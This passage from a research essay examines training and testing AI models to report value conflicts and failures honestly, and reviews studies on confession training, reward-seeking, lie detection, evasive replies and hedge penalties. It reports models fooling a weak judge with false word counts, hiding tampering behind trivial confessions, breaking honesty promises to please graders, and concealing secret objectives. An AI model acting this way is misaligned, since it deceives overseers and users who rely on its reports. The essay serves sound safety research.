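OpenAI tested the argument with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write texts whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled the judge more often as training continued. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model reported nearly 100% of its failures. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment without confession training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the confession reward.

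A small-scale replication used the same task with the open model Qwen3-8B. Throughout 100 training steps, at least 81% of the answers contained false word counts, while the confessions became more honest. A program scored the confessions by counting the words, so the replication shows that a separate honesty reward can work when the scoring is accurate, but not that a fallible judge is good enough.

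The replication also suggests why some confessions are inaccurate. When the prompt required models without confession training to number every word before confessing, most of the inaccurate confessions disappeared. These models had apparently failed to check their work and were not hiding anything. A model confessing about the kidney question could reread the hospital's rules and look for a ranking, but it has no comparable way to check whether it was really undecided.

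Finally, the replication tested system prompts that pushed the model to look compliant. The model still admitted its failures when warned that failed answers would count against its score. But it admitted only about 3% of them when the prompt ordered it to claim full compliance and report no uncertainties. A company that builds a hospital app on such a model could therefore suppress its disclosures with one instruction, unless the model's developer trains it to ignore that instruction.

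### When the judge is reliably wrong

The argument for honesty assumes that a judge will usually accept a true confession. Critics of the method point out that a judge can reject true confessions systematically. Suppose the judge wrongly treats medical ethics as always putting years of life ahead of dependents. It will mark "the rules leave this choice open" as inaccurate every time. Random errors can average out over training, but the model can learn a consistent one. It can then score well by reporting what the judge will accept, even where the judge is wrong, while a truthful model will score poorly in those cases.

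Models could also admit small faults in place of large ones. In one critic's example, the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing that the model tampered with a measurement, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it as wrong. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the model does best to confess to a few trivial faults and leave out the tampering. Confessing to the tampering would be the better choice only if the penalty for getting caught were more than 50 times larger than the penalty for a misunderstood explanation.

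OpenAI's researchers reply that a model rarely knows exactly what a judge will notice, so confessing is the safer choice. They are also considering giving the judge more computing time than the model, and heavily penalizing the model for failing to report tampering or judgement calls. Their best argument for conflict reports is that in hard cases under a safety policy, it may be unclear whether the model should help or refuse, but the confession should clearly mention the difficulty. A judge can therefore reward the model for disclosing a conflict without knowing how to resolve it.

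That reply is convincing for the kidney question, because the judge can read the hospital's rules for itself. It is less convincing for a hidden leaning, which the judge can't detect by reading the rules. The heavy penalty for omissions also needs a matching penalty for inventing conflicts in settled cases, or the model's safest response would be to report a conflict after every answer.

A different criticism is that confession training may make models more thorough without making them more honest. OpenAI's researchers looked for deliberate omissions in confessions from before and after training and found none. If the model wasn't hiding anything before training, there was no dishonesty to correct. The researchers answer that the judges in their evaluations used quite different instructions from the judge in training, so the model had probably not just learned to satisfy one particular judge.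 They accept that greater thoroughness may explain much of the gain, but don't rule out that honesty also improved.

Thoroughness would help the coordinator. A model that quickly answered "Patient A" and then went through the rules line by line might discover that they contain no ranking. But that improvement is no reason to expect the model to reveal a preference it had been concealing.

Even a sincere report may miss a conflict if the model has already argued it away. *Trilemma* (2026) studies AI agents whose tasks set honesty against confidentiality and getting the job done. Of 20 agents that had acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false, 18 argued the doubt away before sending the claim, and 12 of those ended up treating it as true. Similarly, a model that had convinced itself that years of life obviously matter most could later sincerely report that it had faced no conflict.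 A judge could catch this if it read the rules and didn't rely on the model's account.

### Models that learn to please their grader

If models learn to do what their graders reward, confession training could benefit, because its grader rewards honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured this tendency in checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training.

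The researchers gave two copies of each checkpoint further training on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. Each copy then did coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. This is how often it broke the promise:

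| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so late in training the model's honesty depended heavily on the grader's supposed preferences. Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on style, such as which quotation marks to use.

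The 9% is good news for confessions because it shows that a model focused on pleasing its grader can be mostly honest when it believes honesty will be rewarded. But it would be honest for the wrong reason. If it came to believe that the judge preferred confessions that admitted few faults, or that nobody would score a particular confession, it would have little reason to be truthful.

The result is more worrying for the main answer. If a model like the late checkpoint had learned that raters favour decisive answers, it might keep writing them despite knowing that the developer wanted it to admit conflicts. Confessions don't change that incentive. The study did not test confessions or moral dilemmas, and o3 is no longer current, but the growth of the gap suggests that more training could make the problem worse.

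### Honesty training without a separate reward

Models can also be trained to report on themselves without confessions. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples. In each example, the model answered a school-level question and then, when asked whether its answer was true, replied truthfully. Half of the initial answers were correct and half were wrong.

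They tested the model on long tasks whose instructions included a secret objective and an order to keep it confidential. In one, the model had to book flights for visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more. When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective, while the trained model nearly always admitted it and revealed 28% to 100% of its details, depending on the task. When the trained model had no secret objective, it claimed to have one at most 1% of the time. It pursued the objectives as successfully as it had before the training.

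The deliberate mistakes seem to have been necessary. In an unpublished follow-up, training on the truthful reports alone had almost no effect on later tests, because the model already answered such questions truthfully. If the same holds for conflicts, a developer should train on cases where the model currently hides them, since it would learn very little from obvious dilemmas it already acknowledges.

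Li and colleagues' result carries over best to the part of a conflict that appears in the text. The model's instructions contained the secret objective, just as the hospital's rules contain the two considerations. But a leaning towards younger patients that the model picked up in training would not be written anywhere.

In a November 2025 study of honesty and lie detection, Anthropic tested whether a separate channel helps. Training on honest self-reports raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five unfamiliar settings, three of which used models that had learned to lie. Anthropic also tried to teach models that a marked block of text was for honest statements only, but no version of this worked better than training the model to be more honest in general and then asking it to use the block. For the kidney question, a plain follow-up such as "Did the rules determine your choice?"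 might therefore work as well as a confession.

General honesty training also reduces dishonesty that researchers didn't create for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies Chinese models that often give false answers on politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen protests. Fine-tuning on general honesty data was among the most reliable ways to get more truthful answers from them.

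Confession training may be easier to scale than the other methods, which have mostly relied on small, specially written datasets. The judge doesn't need to be told in advance whether an answer broke a rule, so Barak and colleagues say that developers could add confession training to all their ordinary training tasks.

Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* (2026) that models trained to lie often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes many earlier results on lie detection hard to interpret. They also found that Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to four traits it had not been trained to have, including inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. So "I could not decide" in a confession may reflect a habit of admitting things, and a developer should find out how readily a model confesses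 before relying on its confessions.

### Getting the disclosure to the user

A confession helps the coordinator only if somebody requests it and passes it on. Suppose training has reduced conflict reports to 1.7% of main answers, as in the earlier example of a 60 to 40 split. If the hospital's software requests and displays a confession after 5% of the other answers, and 90% of those confessions disclose the conflict, about 6% of coordinators will learn of it. If the software does this after all of the other answers, about 90% will.

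Displaying every confession requires more computing and more reading, and the coordinator may act on "Give it to Patient A" before seeing the confession. The software could prevent that early action by holding the answer until the confession is ready and putting the "uncertainties and conflicts" field above the answer.

If the developer also used that layout to collect preferences, raters would judge the answer and the confession together, and any dislike of stated doubt would count against the confession. To keep the two rewards separate, the developer would have to show raters only the main answer.

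A developer might also want to lower the reward for any decisive answer whose confession reveals a hidden weighting. This would give the model a reason to stop revealing hidden weightings, and ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions may lose their effectiveness if developers use them to train away bad behaviour. It would be safer to find questions that often lead to confessions of conflict, ask people which of these are really unsettled, and write new preference pairs for the unsettled ones. The reward for an answer would then depend on the question and not on what the model confessed.

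## Testing whether a trained model reports real conflicts and only those

After changing the reward, a developer still has to test how the new training affected the model. The model can miss a conflict, by choosing Patient A when the hospital's rules leave the choice open, or raise a false alarm, by reporting a conflict when the rules settle the matter. The test needs to count both errors, because a model that replied "I cannot decide" to every question would get a perfect score if only missed conflicts counted.

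### Models that learn indecision but misplace it

The kidney-allocation study is the closest published test on moral dilemmas. Dickerson and colleagues found that models rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option, then tested whether the coin was the reason by replacing it with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". Indecision stayed rare under every wording, although the wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash expressed it. None of the options described a conflict, so if a model weighed age in favor of one patient and dependents in favor of the other, it had no accurate option to choose.

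Some of the few coin flips came in cases with no conflict to report. When the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped the coin in two cases where the patients differed only in how much they drank. Nothing favoured the heavier drinker in either case, although someone who thinks drinking is irrelevant might call the patients equal.

Four open models that had expressed no indecision before fine-tuning did so in a substantial share of their answers afterwards. In the data that Dickerson and colleagues used, 132 people had each judged 40 pairs of patients and could express indecision by choosing a coin flip. The researchers trained the models to imitate each person's first 30 answers and tested them on the last 10. Qwen-3-14B's accuracy in predicting the answers rose from 45% to 66%, about the same as that of two small conventional classifiers trained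 on the same data.

Over 60% of those coin flips were misplaced, because the person had chosen a patient in those cases. The models also chose a patient in over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

The scoring method may explain part of that error. Each person saw a different set of randomly generated pairs, so the researchers could compare the model's answer with only one person's. Suppose 40% of people would be undecided about a case and 30% would choose each patient. "Flip a coin" would then be the best single guess, but it would still be wrong 60% of the time. Another result from the study suggests that such differences between people are large. A small neural network trained on 20 of one person's answers predicted that person's other 20 with 76% accuracy. The same kind of network reached only 67% when the researchers trained it on everyone's answers without identifying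 who gave each one.

This was supervised fine-tuning, so it is evidence that models can learn to express indecision, but not of how preference training affects that. It is also a reason to label test cases by whether the rules settle them, because one person's hesitation is too noisy a standard.

### Hidden rules for breaking a deadlock

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, used questions for which logic settles whether the given information determines an answer. Suppose someone ranks pizza first, sushi second, burgers third and tiramisu fourth. The ranking doesn't determine whether that person would rather have pizza and tiramisu or sushi and burgers, because pizza ranks above both items in the other meal and tiramisu ranks below both. The kidney question has much the same structure, with each patient ahead on one consideration.

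GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model gpt-oss-120b nearly always picked the bundle with the single favourite item (here, the pizza), even when the other bundle contained 20 items. In one set of these comparisons, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 17% of the time that it couldn't tell, and the other three never did. All four answered correctly when one bundle was better item by item.

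A model could defend such a choice by stating the rule it used, as in the kidney case, where the default is stated. Hosseini and colleagues therefore rescored some of the answers, giving credit for any stated assumption. No model's score rose by more than 17 percentage points. Depending on the model, 70% to 100% of the answers applied the rule without mentioning it.

In the kidney study, two DeepSeek models also based their choice on a single consideration, always picking the younger patient whatever the patients' drinking habits and health. People usually favoured the younger patient too, but sometimes chose the older one if the younger drank heavily and was seriously ill. A tester can look for a hidden rule like this by steadily strengthening Patient B's case, for example with four children instead of two, and checking whether the model ever changes its answer.

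In another task, Hosseini and colleagues gave models a list of up to 150 statements about 100 items, each saying that someone prefers one item to another. If a chain of statements links two items, the list settles which one the person prefers. If no chain exists, the question is open. Some prompts offered the option "there is not enough information to decide" and others left the model to think of it. These are the shares of correct answers with 150 statements and, for settled questions, a chain of nine:

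| Model | Open question, no option | Open question, with option | Settled question, no option | Settled question, with option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

The option stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from missing open questions but made it get two-thirds of the settled ones wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved without this problem. GPT-5.2 would score very well on a test that contained only open questions, but it often gave up before finding the chain of statements. It got every question right when the chain had three statements, 80% when it had five and 17% when it had nine.

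So the settled half of a test needs some cases that take work to settle. For example, the hospital's rules could defer to the regional policy on priority, and a clause several pages into that policy could put dependents first. A model that stops reading too soon will report a conflict that the policy settles.

Hosseini and colleagues asked models whether an item was among a person's top choices when the cut-off fell in the middle of a tie, and offered "uncertain" as an answer. GPT-5.2 chose it 63% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Telling models not to make assumptions didn't reliably help. Letting them write code didn't help with the bundles either, because the models wrote the favourite-item rule into the program.

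These questions concern what someone else's preferences imply, so "it can't be determined" describes the information, not the model's own attempt to decide. The findings apply best to the first requirement for a conflict report, recognizing that the rules leave the choice open. Models stay neutral more often when a prompt includes that option, and a real coordinator won't include it, so the main test should be an open question.

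### Conflicts that a model notices but doesn't mention

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, were able to detect that a question was unanswerable but answered it anyway. Those questions didn't involve conflicting values, but a model could similarly recognize a conflict and not report it.

An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, has more opportunity to do so, because the user may read only its summary of the finished work. Suppose the coordinator asks an agent to complete the allocation form, which has one box for the recipient's name. Even if the agent notices that the rules don't rank age against dependents, it has to either write a name in the box or leave it empty. If it writes "Patient A" and reports only that the form is complete, the coordinator won't learn about the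 conflict.

A tester could compare the agent's working notes with its final message. If the conflict appears in the notes but not in the message, the developer should work on reporting. If it appears in neither, the agent probably never noticed it, and rewarding candour more may not help much.

The test should also run with and without instructions to report problems. A model that passes only with them will fail in another company's product that leaves them out.

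### Replies that only look undecided

If a test counts every reply that doesn't make a choice as a conflict report, it will reward evasion. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models have a view and withhold it. The researchers showed seven models 400 posts from a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions, each in two ways. First they asked the models to evaluate the post as an unnamed person's opinion. Then they sent the same post as a user's own message, with no instruction.

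When replying to users, GPT-5 took no stance on 23.5% of the posts it had partly agreed with and 17.6% of those it had disagreed with. In these replies, models used tactics such as moving the conversation to a broader, less contentious theme.

The user's mood made most of the models evade more often, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed. When the system prompt said that the user had been feeling distressed, the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that turned into no stance rose by 58 percentage points, compared with 63 points for anger. GPT-4o had disagreed with only about 10% of the posts, so these figures come from roughly 40 posts.

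Part of the basic gap may come from the prompts. The first asked for an evaluation and the second didn't, so a reply without a verdict may have suited a user who hadn't requested one. This difference between the prompts can't explain the effect of mood, because the user's message was the same with and without it.

The same method works for conflict reports. A tester could present the two patients as a case at another hospital, then as the coordinator's own case, and then again with the coordinator adding that the decision is keeping them awake. If the model recommends Patient A for the other hospital but tells the distressed coordinator that it can't decide, it is evading the coordinator's question. A report that stays the same in all three versions is more credible, though the model could still be hiding the same leaning each time.

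### When a penalty on hedging makes sense

Developers sometimes punish hedging deliberately. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) is a method for training models to describe images in detail. An AI judge compares each caption with a reference caption, checks every difference against the image and marks the errors. A caption that calls an awning "red or possibly orange" is hard to mark wrong, so a model can protect its score by being vague. The judge's instructions treat such wording as an error when the image is clear. As a further safeguard, the method adjusts the reward:

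adjusted reward = reward × exp(−0.1 × excess hedges)

A program counts hedges such as "possibly", "seems" and "hard to tell", and allows one for every 90 words. Each hedge beyond that multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it to 61% of its original value.

The trained model wrote 1.75 hedges per 100 words without this penalty and 0.89 with it. False claims per caption hardly changed (1.60 without the penalty and 1.52 with it), and missing facts hardly changed either (0.76 and 0.80). Many of the lost hedges were probably unnecessary, because if most of them had reflected real uncertainty, dropping them would likely have led to more false claims.

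A hedge penalty is therefore reasonable when the model can find an answer to most questions and hedging would otherwise go unpenalized. Conflict reports could be overused in the same way. A judge can rarely prove that "I cannot decide" is false, so a model rewarded for saying it could learn to say it everywhere.

The penalty may also fall on doubt that the evidence supports. *ClaimDiff-RL* instructs the judge to excuse uncertainty about an ambiguous image, but the program that counts phrases doesn't take the image into account. In the kidney example, the fuller conflict report has 55 words, too few to be allowed a hedge without penalty. "I cannot decide between them" isn't on the list of phrases, but "could" apparently is, so the report would lose 9.5% of its reward for suggesting that "your ethics committee could set one". Starting from a reward of 1, that loss would divide the report's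 odds by about 2.6 at β = 0.1.

It would be safer to penalize conflict reports only in cases that people have labelled as settled. The settled half of a balanced set of training pairs already applies this penalty, because a response that reports a conflict loses every comparison there.

### An acceptance test on 400 cases

An acceptance test could use 200 unsettled cases and a settled version of each, built like the reward model test cases but on topics absent from the training data. A reply would count as a conflict report only if it gives the reasons for each side and states that the model hasn't been able to choose. The test would count refusals, vague replies and balanced answers separately, so that evaluators don't mistake more evasion for more candour.

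Suppose a developer runs this test before and after retraining a model to report conflicts, with these invented results:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict reports in 200 unsettled cases | 60 | 150 |
| Conflict reports in 200 settled cases | 20 | 90 |
| Detection rate | 30% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 45% |
| Share of reports that are right | 75% | 62.5% |

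The last row is the fraction of reports that were on unsettled cases, which was 60 out of 80 before retraining and 150 out of 240 afterwards.

A developer who looked only at the detection rate would conclude that the retraining had worked well. Overall accuracy also improved. If a conflict report is right in an unsettled case and wrong in a settled one, the original model handled 60 + 180 = 240 cases correctly, and the retrained model handles 150 + 110 = 260.

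That improvement depends on half of the cases being unsettled. Suppose only 100 of every 1,000 questions in real use are unsettled. The original model would make 30 correct reports and 90 false ones. The retrained model would make 75 correct reports and 405 false ones, so only about 16% of its reports would be right. It would handle 570 of the 1,000 questions correctly, compared with 840 for the original. Users who saw that many false reports would probably learn to ignore all of them, including the correct ones.

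Per 1,000 questions, the retrained model catches 45 more conflicts and raises 315 more false alarms. Retraining therefore does more good than harm only if missing a conflict is more than seven times as bad as raising a false alarm. That might be true for organ allocation, but it surely isn't for questions about which laptop to buy.

After retraining, the model reports conflicts much more readily but seems no better at recognizing them. The odds of a conflict report rose from 60:140 to 150:50 in unsettled cases, a factor of 7, and from 20:180 to 90:110 in settled cases, a factor of 7.4. At β = 0.1, a constant bonus of about 0.2 for every conflict report would have had nearly the same effect, since it multiplies the odds by the same factor whether or not the rules settle the case.

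With 200 cases of each kind, the margin of error is about 6 points on the new detection rate and 7 on the new false-alarm rate. These margins are small enough to show that false alarms rose, but too large to rule out a modest gain in discrimination. The developer should add harder settled cases to the training pairs and try again, because changing the size of the bonus would only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

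It helps to set passing thresholds before seeing any results, such as at least 70% detection and at most 15% false alarms. By those thresholds, the retrained model passes on detection but has far too many false alarms.

### Finding out whether preference training is the cause

None of this shows why the original model reported conflicts in only 30% of unsettled cases. Rewarding conflict reports should make them more common whether earlier preference training had suppressed them or the model had never learned to write them. The studies by Dickerson and colleagues and Hosseini and colleagues have the same limitation because they tested fully trained models, which any stage of training could have made decisive. Finding a penalty in the reward model would identify a likely cause, but it wouldn't measure how much that penalty changed the language model.

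Reasoning training is a serious rival explanation. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose final answers a program can check, and declining to answer earns nothing when answers are scored only as right or wrong. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compares two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions, even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made them more accurate. Letting s1.1 reason for longer increased its accuracy but further reduced its abstention. A system prompt describing when a model shouldn't answer increased abstention in both kinds of model, but this is not evidence that the prompt reverses the effect of reasoning training.

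*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same pattern in seven reasoning models, which tended to do worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones while reasoning for at least as long. The researchers compared the models with their instruction-tuned versions and attributed the gap to the reasoning training. Rewarding the models for efficient reasoning improved abstention.

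Both studies used questions that lacked an answer or some necessary information, so they don't show that reasoning training suppresses reports of conflicting values. But many current models receive both reasoning training and preference training, and comparing two finished models can't separate the effects of each. For factual questions, the TruthRL results suggest that preference training isn't what reduces abstention, since RLHF left abstention almost unchanged and a right-or-wrong reward nearly eliminated it.

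The basic experiment compares a checkpoint saved immediately before preference training with one saved immediately after it, using the same 400 cases. Both checkpoints need identical prompts and sampling settings, because adding one answer option changed how often models recognized an open question in tests by Hosseini and colleagues. If the later checkpoint reports fewer conflicts in unsettled cases, preference training made the model report them less often.

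That comparison still doesn't show which part of the preference data was responsible. For that, the developer can start several training runs from the earlier checkpoint and change one thing at a time:

| Training run | Expected result if raters' choices about conflict reports are the cause |
| --- | --- |
| All preference data, unchanged | Conflict reports become rarer |
| Same data without the pairs that contain a conflict report | They fall much less, or not at all |
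| Same data, with a coin toss deciding the winner in those pairs | They fall much less, or not at all |

The coin-toss run changes only the labels and keeps the text the model sees the same. If conflict reports became equally rare in all three runs, the other comparisons would probably be the cause. The model might have learned from thousands of factual questions that "I cannot decide" loses comparisons, and generalized this to the kidney case. Each run should be repeated with several random seeds, because training twice on identical data can produce somewhat different models.

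Varying β, the strength of the penalty, provides another check. Suppose the model reports conflicts in 30% of unsettled cases before training, and raters prefer the decisive answer 60 to 40. The formula for preference training predicts that the rate will fall to 22% at β = 1, 16% at β = 0.5 and 0.7% at β = 0.1. Real training won't match those numbers exactly. But if the raters' preference causes the drop, conflict reports should become rarer as β gets smaller, and a run in which the coin toss decides the winners shouldn't show this trend.

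Outside researchers can do this only if an open model's developers have released checkpoints from each stage, or if they run the preference training themselves. The companies that train the leading models can save the checkpoints they need. In their work on o3, Højmark and colleagues compared checkpoints from a single training run to study whether models learn to please their grader, and the same approach would work for conflict reports.
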